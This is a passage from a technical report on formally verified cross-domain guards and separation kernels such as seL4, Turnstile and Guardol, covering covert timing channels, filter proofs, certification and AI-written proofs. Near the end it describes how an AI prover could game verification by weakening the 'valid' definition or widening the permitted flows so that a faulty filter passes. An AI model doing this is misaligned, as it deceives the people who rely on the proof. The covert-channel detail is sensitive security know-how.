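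Even without acknowledgements, ordinary shared memory has a backward channel. Suppose the harbour's software may write to a page that the secret software may only read. When the secret software reads the page, it brings lines into the cache, which can displace lines that belong to the harbour's software. The harbour's software can then measure the slowdown in its own reads. The secret software can send a message by choosing how many lines to read, even though it has no write permission.

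Sison (2026), in *Where are we with Time Protection?*, compares several solutions that Sethu examined on Cheshire with cache colouring:

- **Copying.** Each side has its own page, and the system copies the data from one to the other when it switches partitions. In measurements, the time the writer needed no longer depended on what the reader had read. The overhead was about 19–34% per page.
- **A separate colour for shared pages.** This keeps the shared data away from the writer's other data, but wastes cache space. The system also has to put the shared part of the cache into a known state at every switch.
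- **Loading the shared data in advance.** Without an instruction to flush part of the cache, the system can try to reach a known state by reading the whole shared buffer at every switch. This still leaked when the buffer had more lines than fitted into a set, because the cache chooses at random which line to replace.

Copying is slow but effective, and it may be fast enough for short weather reports. For larger volumes, Sison's group has moved to Cheshire's divisible cache, which can flush only the section that holds the shared data. In September 2026 the group was still adding the padding this flush needs.

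Signals present a similar problem, because the sender must not be able to tell from the duration of its own system call whether the receiver is already waiting. Sethu reports that in his tests only the intended signals passed between partitions. An appendix to his thesis documents timing channels that already existed on the platform, through the graphics controller, timer drift and the scheduler's data. Anyone who builds a guard on such a system needs to look for channels in every shared device as well as in the caches.

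### What is proved so far

| Mechanism | Built | Measured | Proved for seL4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time protection between isolated partitions | yes, in experimental versions | yes | in progress |
| Reset by `fence.t` | yes, on a reconfigurable chip | yes | no, the proof relies on it as an assumption |
| One-way memory by copying | yes | yes | no |
| One-way memory with the divisible cache | in progress | no published results | no |
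| One-way signals | yes | yes | no |

Nobody outside the manufacturer knows a processor's exact timing, but a proof can treat the duration of each operation as an unknown function of the hardware state that can affect it. If two runs agree on that state, the operation takes the same time in both. The proof then only has to show that secrets cannot affect this state, which is the same kind of argument as for memory. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison et al., 2023) uses this idea to build a model that connects time protection with seL4's existing information-flow proofs.

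The kernel itself is the difficult part. Suppose the kernel reads a value from the secret software's memory during the link's turn and then ignores it. The result of the system call is correct, but the read leaves a trace in the cache. The prover therefore has to account for every address the kernel touches. Refinement helps less than usual because the C code touches addresses that do not appear in the specification.

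The team first tried to record all touched addresses in the specification. This broke so many assumptions that at least 685 places in the existing proofs still needed repair after the first round of fixes. The team now aims to prove that the kernel never holds a reference to an object outside a fixed set of permitted addresses. In *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection*, Liang (2025) demonstrated a proof method on a small part of the kernel and argued that it would scale to the rest. As of September 2026, the proof for the full specification was still in progress, and it covers only partitions that do not communicate at all.

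One-way communication also needs a more precise policy. In seL4's earlier proofs, if A may send data to B, then B may learn anything about A. For the weather link, the secret software may learn what the harbour's software wrote, but the harbour's software must learn nothing from the cache about what the secret software read. *Formalising the Prevention of Microarchitectural Timing Channels by Operating Systems* (Sison, Buckley and colleagues, 2023) gives a machine-checked definition that can distinguish such permitted flows from hidden ones. Sison's group plans to use it to verify the new communication mechanisms, but had not done so as of September 2026.

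## Guards and filters with proofs

A proved separation kernel can ensure that messages from the secret network have to pass through the guard, but not that the guard makes the right decision. That needs separate proofs. To see what they should state, suppose that each harbour report is five bytes long. Two bytes hold a coordinate x and two hold a coordinate y, both in tenths of a mile within a square 100 miles wide. The last byte holds a checksum c, which reveals most transmission errors. The guard applies this rule:

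```
valid(m):   m is exactly 5 bytes long
            x ≤ 999  and  y ≤ 999
            c = (x + y) mod 256
```

If x is 412 and y is 87, for example, c must be 243. The designer of such a guard has three things to prove:

1. no data can reach the outgoing link without passing through the guard;
2. the guard accepts a message exactly when the rule allows it;
3. the guard sends on the message it checked and nothing more.

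The platform is responsible for preventing bypass. The other two claims concern the guard's own program, and one theorem about the harbour filter can state both:

```
for every byte string m:
    if valid(m):   filter(m) = m
    otherwise:     filter(m) = nothing
```

Even with a correct filter, a guard can leak data through its network driver. An Ethernet frame has to carry at least 46 bytes, so the driver must pad a short report. If the driver shares memory with the guard and pads with whatever was already there, it could send secrets that the guard never examined. The harbour system prevents this by giving the driver its own partition, which holds only data that the guard has passed.

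The evidence for four systems differs widely:

| System | No bypass | Accepts what the rule allows | Sends only what it checked | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turnstile | proved for a model of the processor's microcode | formal specification, no finished proof reported | no proof reported | in service |
| Guardol filters | depends on the guard that runs them | provable for the filter's source program | outside the language | ran on three existing guards |
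| Desktop Compositor | relies on hardware and seL4 | proved for a model of its software | proved for the same model | becoming a prototype in 2021 |
| vCDS | relies on seL4, without a separation proof for its processor type | no proof reported | no proof reported | prototype |

### Turnstile

Rockwell Collins built the Turnstile guard under contract to the NSA, using the AAMP7G, a processor for which it had already proved separation. *Turnstile* (Bortz, Greve and colleagues, 2007) describes how the company kept the critical part small. Three Linux computers inside the box handle the connections to the secret network, the less classified network and an audit network. The AAMP7G controls circuits called guard data movers, which carry messages between these computers. Separate partitions on the AAMP7G hold the guard for outgoing messages, the guard for incoming messages, the audit function,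 the self-tests and the start-up code.

Customers could install their own network software on the Linux computers without touching the code that decides what passes. Hostile software on the secret side's Linux computer can submit any message, but the message still has to go through a data mover. The separation proof covers the AAMP7G's microcode and not the data movers, so the claim that nothing bypasses the guard also depends on other evidence about those circuits.

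A Turnstile rule names a destination and a condition on the message's tags. The administrator builds the condition from the operators AND, OR, NOT, EQUAL and CONTAINS. One rule, for example, passes messages that have the classification "top secret" and a tag that permits release to Australia. The engineers defined the meaning of these rules as a function in ACL2, which they could also run on sample messages. The function returns "undefined", rather than true or false, when a rule tests a tag that the message lacks. If a test on a missing tag counted as false, the rule "NOT (classification EQUAL top secret)" would pass a message with no classification at all.

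The engineers aimed to show that the guard applies the rules correctly by proving that its binary code computes the same result as the ACL2 function. Their tools extracted the possible paths through the binary and combined them with an ACL2 model of the processor. The proof also required routine conditions to hold, for example that the program's stack is large enough and never overlaps its code. Bortz and colleagues presented this method but did not report a finished proof.

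Turnstile has the strongest record of use among these systems. *High-Performance Regular Expression Processing for Cross-Domain Systems with High Assurance Requirements* (Hardin and Slind, 2014) reports that it was accredited at the highest protection level of DCID 6/3, a US intelligence directive, and that several applications were using it. Rockwell Collins also made MicroTurnstile, a guard for USB connections in soldiers' equipment that is about the size of a stick of gum. *SecureOne high assurance program from Rockwell Collins uses tools from AdaCore* (McHale, 2012) describes a third product, SecureOne, for which engineers moved Turnstile's guard software from the AAMP7G to a commercial real-time operating system. The AAMP7G's separation proof therefore does not apply to SecureOne.

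### Guardol

Guards from different vendors had different rule languages, so an organisation with several of them had to write and check the same policy in each language. Rockwell Collins and the University of Minnesota designed Guardol, a language for writing a filter once, proving properties of it and generating code for many guards. It resembles the programming language Ada and adds data types for nested messages such as XML or email.

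Slind (2013), in *Automated Deductive Translation of Guardol Programs and Specifications into SMT-Provable Properties*, says that every guard should finish on every message and that no message should make it crash. Other properties depend on the policy. One example is a filter for radar reports about moving vehicles. It checks that the classification field is 5, that the classification system is "US", that four bits of a security code have the right values and that the exercise number is 128 or 129. Each failed check sets a bit in the result, so a result of 0 means that the report has passed. A property to prove might be that the classification is 5 whenever the result is 0.

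The proof checker HOL4 contains a definition of what each Guardol statement does. For every procedure, the system constructs a mathematical function and proves in HOL4 that running the procedure has the same effect as applying the function. The property to be proved then becomes a statement about functions, which an automatic solver tries to prove. Such solvers cannot handle recursion by themselves, but a filter for nested messages has to call itself on each inner part. The Guardol team therefore added a method for common recursive functions on trees, such as size or height, and used HOL4 to set up the induction.

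*Introduction to the Guardol Language and Verification System* (Hardin, Slind and colleagues, 2011) reports that the Guardol system can prove difficult properties fully automatically. The system can also fail to prove a true property, for instance by choosing the wrong induction. Slind found it difficult to give the programmer useful feedback when this happens.

A customer's request for regular expressions, which are patterns for text, led Hardin and Slind to prove in HOL4 that a matching procedure accepts a string exactly when the string belongs to the set that the pattern defines. A filter needs this kind of proof. The matcher removes one letter at a time and works out which pattern the rest of the string must match. For example, the pattern `[a-t]*` stands for any sequence of the letters a to t. When the matcher tests "combat", the rest of the word must still match `[a-t]*` after each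 letter is removed. The empty string left at the end matches, so the matcher accepts the word. It rejects "wombat" because "w" is outside the range and no continuation can match.

This matcher is slow, so the generated code uses a table instead. For each state and possible next character, the table gives the state that follows. In 2014 Hardin and Slind had not yet proved by machine that the table always gives the same answer as the matcher. Their 2015 paper, *Achieving High Speed and High Assurance in a Hardware-Based Cross-Domain System*, lists a formal proof of the translation from matcher to table among Guardol's advantages.

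A Guardol theorem about a filter does not by itself show that the whole guard is correct, for two reasons. First, Guardol translates the filter into Ada and an ordinary compiler then produces the binary, so the theorem covers the running code only if both translations are correct. Second, Guardol deliberately leaves out input and output. A pattern filter returns only a verdict, and other software has to fetch the message and then send or drop it. If that software sends a different buffer from the one the filter read, the guard could release an unchecked message even though the theorem holds.

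Guardol filters have run on Turnstile, MicroTurnstile and Raytheon's High-Speed Guard. In a demonstration on Turnstile, a proved pattern matcher checked the full text of log messages entering the secret network, which protected the network from malformed input. The matcher did not check messages leaving the network. For those, the guard used its traditional rules, which tested the destination address, protocol, port number and a priority value.

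### The Cross Domain Desktop Compositor

An analyst who works on a secret and an unclassified network usually needs two computers with separate screens. The Cross Domain Desktop Compositor, a device from Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group (DSTG) and its research partners, shows windows from both computers on one screen while the networks stay physically separate. The device's main decision is where to send keyboard and mouse input, which goes to whichever computer the analyst has selected.

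*The Cross Domain Desktop Compositor*, by Beaumont, McCarthy and Murray, describes an early version of the compositor built entirely in hardware, which needs no trusted software. According to DSTG's brochure *Cross Domain Desktop Compositor*, each computer treats the device as a monitor and encodes the position and size of its windows in the video signal. The compositor cuts out the windows, combines them and gives each one a coloured border that the computers cannot forge.

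A later version handles the keyboard and mouse in software on seL4, which makes the device more flexible but adds a risk. If the screen shows that the secret network is active while the switching software is still set to the unclassified one, a password the analyst types for the secret network goes to the unclassified network. To prevent this, the indicator and the switch must agree whenever the software handles a keystroke.

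The proof is difficult because several programs run at the same time and share memory, so one of them could change the indicator between two steps of another. *COVERN* (Murray, Sison and Engelhardt, 2018) presents a logic for such programs. A lock protects the indicator and the switch setting. A program that holds the lock may assume that the two agree, and it must make them agree again before it releases the lock. The keystroke buffer counts as secret while the indicator shows the secret network and as unclassified otherwise. Using these rules, the paper gives a machine-checked proof that a model of the device's security-critical software does not leak secret input.

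*Verifying that a compiler preserves concurrent value-dependent information-flow security* (2019), by Sison and Murray, extended such a proof to compiled code. They compiled a smaller model of about 150 lines into about 250 simple processor instructions and proved that the compiled version was also secure. The models are written in a small research language, whereas the device runs ordinary software. DSTG's undated brochure lists a feasibility study on verifying the real application code as a next step.

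Murray (2018) acknowledged in *Concurrent, Compositional Declassification without Reinventing the Wheel* that COVERN could not handle declassification, the deliberate release of secret information. This is a serious limitation for a guard, whose purpose is declassification. He proposed a second method, in which every release must satisfy a stated condition. In one of his examples, a program may release a value only if it was the last value sent to the secret output and the last input on the unclassified channel was 1. Such a condition could express that a person has seen and approved exactly what is about to be released.

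The device also relies on people noticing which network is active. In a study of 21 users, summarised by the research network CPS-VO, 19 behaved securely even when this took more effort, but nobody was trying to deceive them. DSTG's *Innovative computing device wins Eureka Prize* (2021) reports that the compositor was moving from laboratory to prototype, with a production-ready device expected in the first half of 2022. It describes the compositor as backed by "mathematically verified security guarantees". Those guarantees come from the proofs about seL4 and the models.

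### vCDS

Daughety and colleagues describe vCDS, their design for the US Air Force, as the first cross-domain system on a formally verified trusted computing base. This is true only in a narrow sense, because Turnstile had used a processor with a machine-checked separation proof 14 years earlier. However, that proof covered only a model of the microcode.

In 2010, Andronick and colleagues also described a cross-domain device on seL4 that connects one terminal to several classified networks, one at a time. A large, untrusted Linux program routes the traffic. When the user switches networks, a small trusted program deletes this router, clears its memory and the terminal's network card, and starts a fresh router for the other network. The trusted program had about 1,500 lines and the kernel about 7,500, so fewer than 9,000 lines needed verification, compared with millions in Linux. The researchers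 proved in Isabelle that no information flows between networks in a model of this design. They had yet to prove that the trusted program's code matches the model.

The vCDS prototype runs two Linux virtual machines on seL4, one for the low side and one for the high side. The low side writes data into memory that the high side can read, and an optional guard checks anything that goes back. The guard compares a cryptographic hash to check that the data is unaltered, then filters packets by source address, port and other properties. Daughety and colleagues report no proof for the guard.

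seL4's integrity and confidentiality proofs also do not cover the prototype's platform, because it uses an AMD EPYC, an x86 server processor. A redesign for 64-bit Arm could use them, since Proofcraft (2026) has completed both proofs for that platform. Even then, the shared memory that Daughety and colleagues call a data diode would need time protection, because the low side may be able to detect the high side's reads through the cache.

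The prototype moved and processed about 151 million bytes per second (1.2 gigabits per second) from low to high, 30% less than an ordinary Linux process. That is fast enough for many uses, but it was measured in the direction where secrecy does not depend on the guard.

Daughety and colleagues conceded that they had no way to verify the system's configuration. They later built a tool for this, which they describe in *Auditing a Software-Defined Cross Domain Solution Architecture*. The designer labels each component with its sensitivity, and the tool searches the system's description for connections that would let data or access rights leak. It can find a connection that bypasses the guard, but it does not check the guard's decisions.

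### Filters generated from a format

Programmers often hand-write a filter's parser, the part that reads a message. The parser has to follow lengths and offsets that an attacker chooses, and one missed check can let the attacker take over the guard. A safer method is to describe the format once and let a tool generate both the parser and its proof.

EverParse, from Microsoft Research, does this for binary formats. It turns a description like the harbour rule into C code, with machine-checked proofs that the parser accepts exactly the messages the description allows and never reads beyond the end of a message. The generated code also never reads the same byte twice, so a sender who can still change the message can't get one value checked and a different one used. Microsoft uses EverParse parsers in Hyper-V, the software that runs virtual machines in its Azure cloud. EverParse doesn't cover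 copying and sending the message afterwards, so a guard's designer would have to prove that part separately.

The compiler is a further gap, and in 2014 Hardin and Slind were investigating CakeML as a way to close it. CakeML is a programming language whose compiler has a machine-checked proof that the binary behaves as the source program does. Rockwell Collins, by then part of Collins Aerospace, later used CakeML in a research programme of the US defence agency DARPA. An engineer writes the filter's rule into a model of the whole system, and a tool generates a CakeML program that enforces the rule. The filter can then run in its own partition on seL4. The proof covers the filter's binary code, but the code that carries messages in and out of the filter still needs separate evidence.

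Proofs can also start from an existing binary. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of the Signal messenger's protocol library at the level of Arm machine code, without changing the library. The same approach could in principle cover a guard already in service.

A filter can also be a circuit on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose wiring the designer can configure. Software on the main processor then cannot alter the filter while it runs, provided that it cannot reconfigure the chip. Hardin and Slind adapted Guardol to generate such circuits from patterns. The circuit examines one byte per clock tick and needs an extra tick after every eight bytes to fetch more data. At 167 million ticks per second, this gives

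```
167 million × 8/9 × 8 bits ≈ 1.2 gigabits per second
```

Simulations supported this figure, but in 2015 the team had not yet measured it on a chip.

Pattern circuits have a fixed number of states, so they cannot check brackets that can be nested to any depth. In *Secure Cross-Domain Data Validation with Field Programmable Gate Arrays*, Cliche, Brock and colleagues describe a filter they built for JSON, a common text format that allows such nesting. Their tool turns a formal grammar into parser tables, then turns the tables into a circuit. The parser uses a stack to record which brackets are still open. A second circuit controls which processor core may read or write each block of memory on the chip. A message that fails the check never reaches the receiver's memory.

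The link carried up to 10 megabits per second with checking switched on. Checking reduced the data rate by at most 28% and added no more than 0.4 milliseconds per message. The link is far slower than the simulated pattern filter, but its speed was measured on real hardware and includes the transfer between two virtual machines. Cliche and colleagues call the filter "formally verifiable" because it comes from a formal grammar. They do not report a machine-checked proof that the circuit accepts exactly what the grammar allows, so an error in the table generator or the circuit compiler could still let a forbidden message through.

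### How much a valid message can hide

Suppose the harbour filter has a complete proof, down to the circuit. Hostile software on the secret side can still choose which valid report to send. The coordinates x and y can each take 1,000 values. The checksum adds no freedom, because x and y determine it, and the hostile software can calculate it as easily as anyone else. The number of valid reports, and the information that one of them can carry, are therefore

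```
1,000 × 1,000 × 1 = 1,000,000 valid reports
log2(1,000,000)   ≈ 19.9 bits
```

Five bytes can form about 1.1 trillion different messages, so the filter rejects all but roughly one in a million. Yet 13 valid reports can carry a 256-bit encryption key, so sending one report an hour could leak the key in 13 hours.

A ship that jumps around at random would attract attention, so the designer might add a rule that neither coordinate may change by more than 20 miles between reports. Each coordinate then has up to 401 possible values, and a report can still carry log2(401 × 401) ≈ 17.3 bits. The hostile software can draw less attention by reporting the true position in whole miles and changing only the tenths, which keeps the error in each coordinate under a mile. This leaves 100 combinations, or 6.6 bits per report, so sending the key takes 39 hours.

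Rounding works better because if the guard rounds both coordinates down to a multiple of ten miles, the tenths disappear, and the hostile software has to falsify the ship's position by miles to send anything. The theorem now states that the filter returns the rounded report, instead of the original, for a valid message. There are still 100 possible reports, so the upper limit is again 6.6 bits, but the harbour authority could detect false positions by radar. To prevent false positions altogether, the guard would have to take the position from a source that the secret software cannot influence.

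Existing filters leave more room for hidden data than the harbour rule does. In Slind's radar example, the filter fixes four of the security code's 16 bits, leaving 12 free, and the choice between exercise numbers 128 and 129 adds one more. These two minor fields can therefore carry 13 hidden bits, unless the checks he omitted from the example restrict them further. The log pattern from the Turnstile demonstration allows values of up to 30 letters, digits and underscores. Each value can hold about 179 bits (30 × log2(63)), and the pattern doesn't limit the number of values. The demonstration used the pattern only to check incoming messages, so this didn't affect secrecy, but the pattern would make a poor outgoing filter. Free text, including text written by an AI model, can hide far more data.

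A format can also allow several ways to write the same data. The JSON message `{"x":412,"y":87}` has eight places between its symbols where a space doesn't change the meaning. The sender can hide eight bits by adding or omitting a space at each place. A grammar filter accepts all these versions. The guard can close this channel by extracting the two numbers and writing a new message in one fixed form, or the designer can choose a format that has only one valid encoding for each report.

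Counting the valid messages gives an upper limit on how much information their contents can hide, and a proof can show that the filter enforces that limit. Neither can show that the permitted content is harmless. Turnstile's rules, for instance, test a message's tags, so a correct guard will release a secret report if hostile software can attach a false "releasable" tag to it. A filter that blocks forbidden words will pass the same information in other words. The report x = 412, y = 87 may be harmless for a supply ship entering port and highly secret for a submarine. The five bytes are identical in both cases, so the people who write the policy have to decide which vessels may report at all.

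## What a proof adds to a certification, and what it costs

The harbour guard must be certified before the navy can connect it to its secret network. A laboratory working under the Common Criteria reads the security policy and the design, compares the design with the code, runs tests, tries to break in, and checks how the vendor controls versions and delivers the product. A machine-checked proof can do some of this work better than a human reviewer, but it doesn't help with the rest, and it is expensive to produce and keep up to date.

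### What a proof can replace

The contribution depends on whether the proof covers a model of the kernel or the code itself:

| Evidence | Proof about a model, as for INTEGRITY-178B | Proof about the code, as for seL4 |
|---|---|---|
| Match between policy and specification | replaces the written argument | replaces the written argument |
| Match between levels of design | strengthens it | replaces it |
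| Match between design and code | leaves it to people | replaces the comparison |
| Tests | no effect | could replace some tests of the code, but none of the hardware |
| Vulnerability analysis | narrows the search | narrows it further |
| Timing channels | no effect | no effect |
| Configuration of permitted flows | no effect | strengthens the check |
| Version control and delivery | no effect | no effect |

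The evaluator first needs to know which policy the kernel enforces and whether its specification satisfies that policy. Without a proof, the vendor writes a long argument in prose and the evaluator looks for gaps. If there is a proof, the evaluator can run the proof checker. The US National Academies note that a third party can audit a formal proof automatically, without having to trust its reasoning, but that a formal model is useful only if it is faithful to the system. The evaluator still has to read the policy, because a proof can succeed even when the policy is useless.

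The largest gain is in the match between design and code. A proof like seL4's spares people the comparison by eye that INTEGRITY-178B needed.

Even EAL7 requires thorough testing, whatever the vendor has proved. Tests of individual C functions add little once a proof covers every input, but a test on the finished machine also exercises the boot code, the assembly code, the caches and the processor, which the proof assumes work correctly. For example, checking the proof could not have revealed the cache fault that could crash seL4 until July 2026, but a test that made the right three calls in the right order would have crashed the machine. A laboratory that trusts the proof could reasonably move its testing time from the kernel's C code to the parts the proof doesn't cover.

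A published list of assumptions also gives people who try to break in a short list of targets, such as devices that write directly to memory and registers that the kernel forgets to save. seL4's confidentiality proof makes much of the manual search unnecessary for covert channels that use memory or registers in the model. Timing channels still need measurement. Klein and colleagues describe an automatic analysis of seL4's binary code that gives an upper limit on the duration of each system call. This limit helps an evaluator judge whether one program can make another miss a deadline, but it does not close a timing channel, because a hostile program can still send a message by varying durations below the limit.

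A proof cannot establish that a deployed machine is running the verified kernel. That depends on the vendor's build servers, the signature on the delivered software and the person who installs it, so the evaluator has to examine all of these, just as for any other product.

### Raise the Bar

American cross-domain systems also have to satisfy Raise the Bar, a set of requirements from an NSA office that oversees such systems across the government. *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)* (Adam, 2023), a Defense Department presentation, says the requirements apply to every cross-domain system the US government operates and to those developed for its foreign military sales. The office updates the requirements every year, and a system has to be on its approved list before anyone may deploy it.

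Outsiders cannot tell whether Raise the Bar gives credit for formal proof, because the requirements are on Intelink, a restricted government network. The public description, NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*, calls Raise the Bar a strategy for improving the design, development, assessment and use of cross-domain systems and does not mention proof. Adam's account of the approval process does not mention it either. It lists eight kinds of assessment, including a full laboratory test of every feature, a test of all changes since the last test, and tests at the site where the system will run. On this evidence, a proof probably does not exempt a vendor from any test, although it may help the product pass.

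One approved system does run on a kernel whose earlier version had a formal proof. According to Green Hills Software, its INTEGRITY-178 tuMP operating system runs a small cross-domain device that Collins Aerospace makes for a US Navy training system. The company says the kernel's ability to meet Raise the Bar is "directly rooted" in its earlier certification under the SKPP, the NSA's former profile for separation kernels. This vendor's explanation of its own success does not show that the NSA gave weight to the ACL2 proof. The proof was also for INTEGRITY-178B, whereas tuMP is a later version for multicore processors.

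### Faults that other methods had missed

Proofs have a good record of finding faults, including in a standard that engineers had used for years. ARINC 653 defines how programs on a shared aircraft computer use the kernel beneath them. Zhao, Sanán and colleagues modelled a large part of it in Isabelle and tried to prove that information flows only along permitted channels. *Refinement-Based Specification and Security Analysis of Separation Kernels* reports six flaws that could leak information, found in the standard itself and in three kernels that follow it: the commercial VxWorks 653 and the open-source XtratuM and POK.

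One of the leaks comes from message queues. If the harbour's weather software sends reports to the secret network through an ARINC 653 queue, the result of each send call shows whether the queue is full. Hostile software on the secret side can leave the queue full to send a 1 or empty it to send a 0. The Pump, the buffer with random delays, addresses a similar channel, but this one can be read without a clock. An attempt to prove noninterference therefore fails and reveals the leak.

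The designers of ARINC 653 included this feature for safety, because a program that knows its messages are not getting through can react. A reviewer who checks a kernel against the standard would find that it behaves correctly. Finding the leak requires comparing the standard itself with a confidentiality policy.

In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues report 160 bugs in their kernel's C code. Testing, early use and static analysis (an automatic search of source code for likely errors) had found 16 of them. The proof that the C code matches the executable specification found the other 144. Most were simple slips, such as typing errors or misreadings of the specification, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. An earlier proof, that the executable specification matches the abstract one, had led to about 200 changes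 in the executable specification and 300 in the abstract one. About half of these changes corrected errors in algorithms or design.

These figures show that the proof revealed ordinary programming errors in code that had already been checked with the usual tools. They do not show how many bugs a certified kernel contains, because seL4 was new research code when the proof began, and a commercial kernel that has flown in aircraft for ten years has had much more testing.

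### Bugs in verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for bugs that survive a proof. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, they examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep data consistent across several computers and come with machine-checked proofs. By reading the code and testing it, they found 16 bugs:

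| Where the bugs lay | Number |
|---|---|
| Unverified code that connects the proved part to the network, files and clients | 11 |
| Specification | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |

"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" found no errors in the proved protocols, but the unverified code connecting them to the rest of the system often behaved differently from what the proofs assumed. For example, a client of Verdi's data store could hide extra commands inside its input because unverified code split the input incorrectly. Other bugs in the connecting code crashed servers or lost data.

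IronFleet's specification was too weak because it did not require each client request to take effect exactly once, so a server that carried out some requests twice could have passed verification. The bugs in the verification tools are rarer but more disturbing, because one could make the tool report success after somebody interrupted the prover.

A guard has the same weak points, especially in the code that carries messages to and from a proved filter. Fonseca and colleagues then built testing tools for the boundaries between verified and unverified code that could automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs. A laboratory examining a verified guard would benefit from concentrating its tests on those boundaries too.

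The three systems were research prototypes, and a product team would probably have found some of these bugs earlier. But the study still counts against any argument that a proved component needs little further testing.

### The price of a proof

Designing and programming seL4 took 2.2 person-years, and the proof that the C code matches the specification took about 20. Nine of those 20 went into general tools and libraries that other projects can use, and 11 went into proving the kernel itself. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues estimated that a second kernel of this kind would need about six person-years of proof, or eight including design and programming. By their calculation, this is about twice the effort needed for an ordinary kernel with no special assurance.

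Heiser has put the cost of seL4 at roughly $400 per line of code. He compares this with an industry rule of thumb of about $1,000 per line for a product at EAL6. For the 8,700 lines of C in the original kernel, this gives

```
seL4, including the proof:    8,700 × $400   ≈ $3.5 million
typical EAL6 product:         8,700 × $1,000 = $8.7 million
```

The comparison is encouraging but favours seL4, because the EAL6 figure includes documents, tests and laboratory evaluation that a vendor would still need after completing the proof. That figure is also a rule of thumb that nobody can check, since vendors do not publish these costs. The figures support the more modest conclusion that a proof about the code costs no more than the kind of evaluation that high-security products already undergo. By comparison, Adam says that developing a new cross-domain system takes at least two to five years and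 costs millions of dollars.

seL4 was also a favourable case because its designers and provers worked together from the start. They could run the Haskell prototype in a simulator, and if part of the design was hard to reason about, they could change it before anyone had written the C code.

A kernel is harder to verify if its designers did not plan for verification. For the European Space Agency, Sanán, Butterfield and Hinchey studied what it would take to verify a partitioning kernel for spacecraft. *Separation Kernel Verification* (2014) describes how they wrote a security model and a reference specification in Isabelle and translated XtratuM's C code into the same language, partly by machine. They wrote the relations between these levels by hand but attempted only some of the proofs. The study shows that the modelling was feasible, but not how much effort the proofs would take. For seL4,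 the proofs took most of the effort.

A smaller proof can fit a tight schedule and budget. The summit abstracts (seL4, 2026) describe a project in which the company Galois had to verify an Ethernet driver for a system already in service. The team lacked the time and money to rewrite the driver in a language designed for verification, so it kept the existing C code and verified it with CN, a tool from the University of Cambridge. It replaced the seL4 system calls with minimal specifications and modeled the network card from the manufacturer's datasheet. The specifications and the model are both assumptions that a tester should check. Another abstract from the same summit warns that datasheets are often wrong or incomplete.

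### What happens when the code changes

A Common Criteria certificate applies to one version of a product. If the vendor fixes a fault, even by changing a single line, the new version has no certificate until somebody examines the change. Under Raise the Bar, a laboratory has to test all changes since the last assessment. Systems in service need regular patches, so vendors pay for assurance repeatedly, and some customers may run an old certified version with known faults because the new one has not passed yet.

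Like a certification, a proof applies to one version, but it makes the effects of a change easier to find because the checker reruns all the proofs and stops at each one that no longer works. By 2014 the seL4 team had maintained its proofs this way for almost a decade. Klein and colleagues counted 480,000 lines of proofs and specifications for a kernel of about 10,000 lines.

The size of a code change is a poor guide to the effort needed to repair the proof. Local optimisations of seL4's code usually required little proof work. Adding interrupts, address spaces and Arm page tables was a large extension, and reverification took one and a half to two person-years. The team later introduced reply capabilities, which let a program answer a caller exactly once. This affected less than 5% of the code but took about one person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort, because it invalidated facts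 that proofs throughout the kernel relied on.

Moving to another processor can be just as demanding. To extend the security proofs to 64-bit Arm, Proofcraft had to account for virtual processors and floating-point units. Unlike objects in memory, these can leave their contents in physical registers after the kernel switches to another program. Proofcraft needed new proof techniques to show that one program could not read what another had left in those registers.

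Repairing a proof is a particular problem when a security patch is urgent. If the harbour guard's vendor learns of a serious fault in verified code, it may be able to write the correction in a day but need months to repair the proof. The navy then has to run either the old version with a known fault or the patched version without a complete proof. The patched version is usually the better choice, provided the vendor says which theorems no longer hold.

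Vendors can reduce the problem by keeping code that changes often out of the verified part. ABB, which makes control systems for power and transport, has evaluated an seL4 platform for this purpose. The seL4 abstract on its work describes a mechanism for updating less critical software without disturbing the isolation or timing of certified functions on the same machine. The same idea would let the harbour guard's vendor replace network software every month without changing the filter or the kernel. If the separation proof still holds, an evaluator would then have to examine only the new network software and the configuration.

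### Proofs written by AI

AI systems can now write many of the proofs that made seL4 so expensive. An Isabelle proof is text, so a language model can produce it, and the checker rejects any step that does not follow. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) describes a small model (seven billion parameters) that proved 51.7% of 660 theorems drawn from every part of the seL4 proofs. Earlier attempts on seL4 had reached 27.1%. In *Stepwise* (2026), a language model proposes several next steps, Isabelle tries them, and a search program continues from the most promising results. This method proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in its seL4 test. The two tests used different theorems, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

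At a success rate of 77.6%, a project with 1,000 theorems would leave 224 for people or a stronger system, probably including the hardest. The tests were also easier than new work in that people had already found the right theorems, put them in a useful order and established that they were true. In a new project, much of the effort goes into discovering which facts the proof needs. However, a seven-billion-parameter model is very small by the standards of late 2026, so the first result probably understates what the strongest systems can do. AlphaProof Code's results on the Signal library suggest the same.

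Reducing the work that proofs take would help most with maintaining them. After a change to the kernel, the theorems stay mostly the same and only their proofs need repair, so an AI system could do much of the repair overnight.

People still have to review the statement of the theorem. For the harbour filter, the theorem is that the filter passes a message exactly when `valid` allows it. An AI system that cannot prove this for a faulty filter could change the definition of `valid` to also allow the messages the filter wrongly accepts. The proof would then succeed, and the checker would accept it. The AI system could likewise make a separation proof succeed by adding the secret number h to the permitted sources of the outgoing link.

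A reviewer of AI-written proofs should therefore read the final theorem, every definition it uses and every assumption. They should also check that no step uses Isabelle's command for accepting a statement without a proof, which is meant for drafts. They don't need to read the individual proof steps, which make up most of the text. John Hatcliff of Kansas State University and his colleagues are building a system in which AI agents develop seL4-based software, including its models, code and verification. They specify when a person must carry out audits and check the design and the stated properties.

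Martin Dehnel-Wild, who formerly led the UK government's formal methods team, argues that AI is rapidly making formal methods easier to adopt. If he is right, the scarce skill will be judging a specification, and evaluators will need it as much as vendors do.

### PikeOS in Europe and seL4 in Britain

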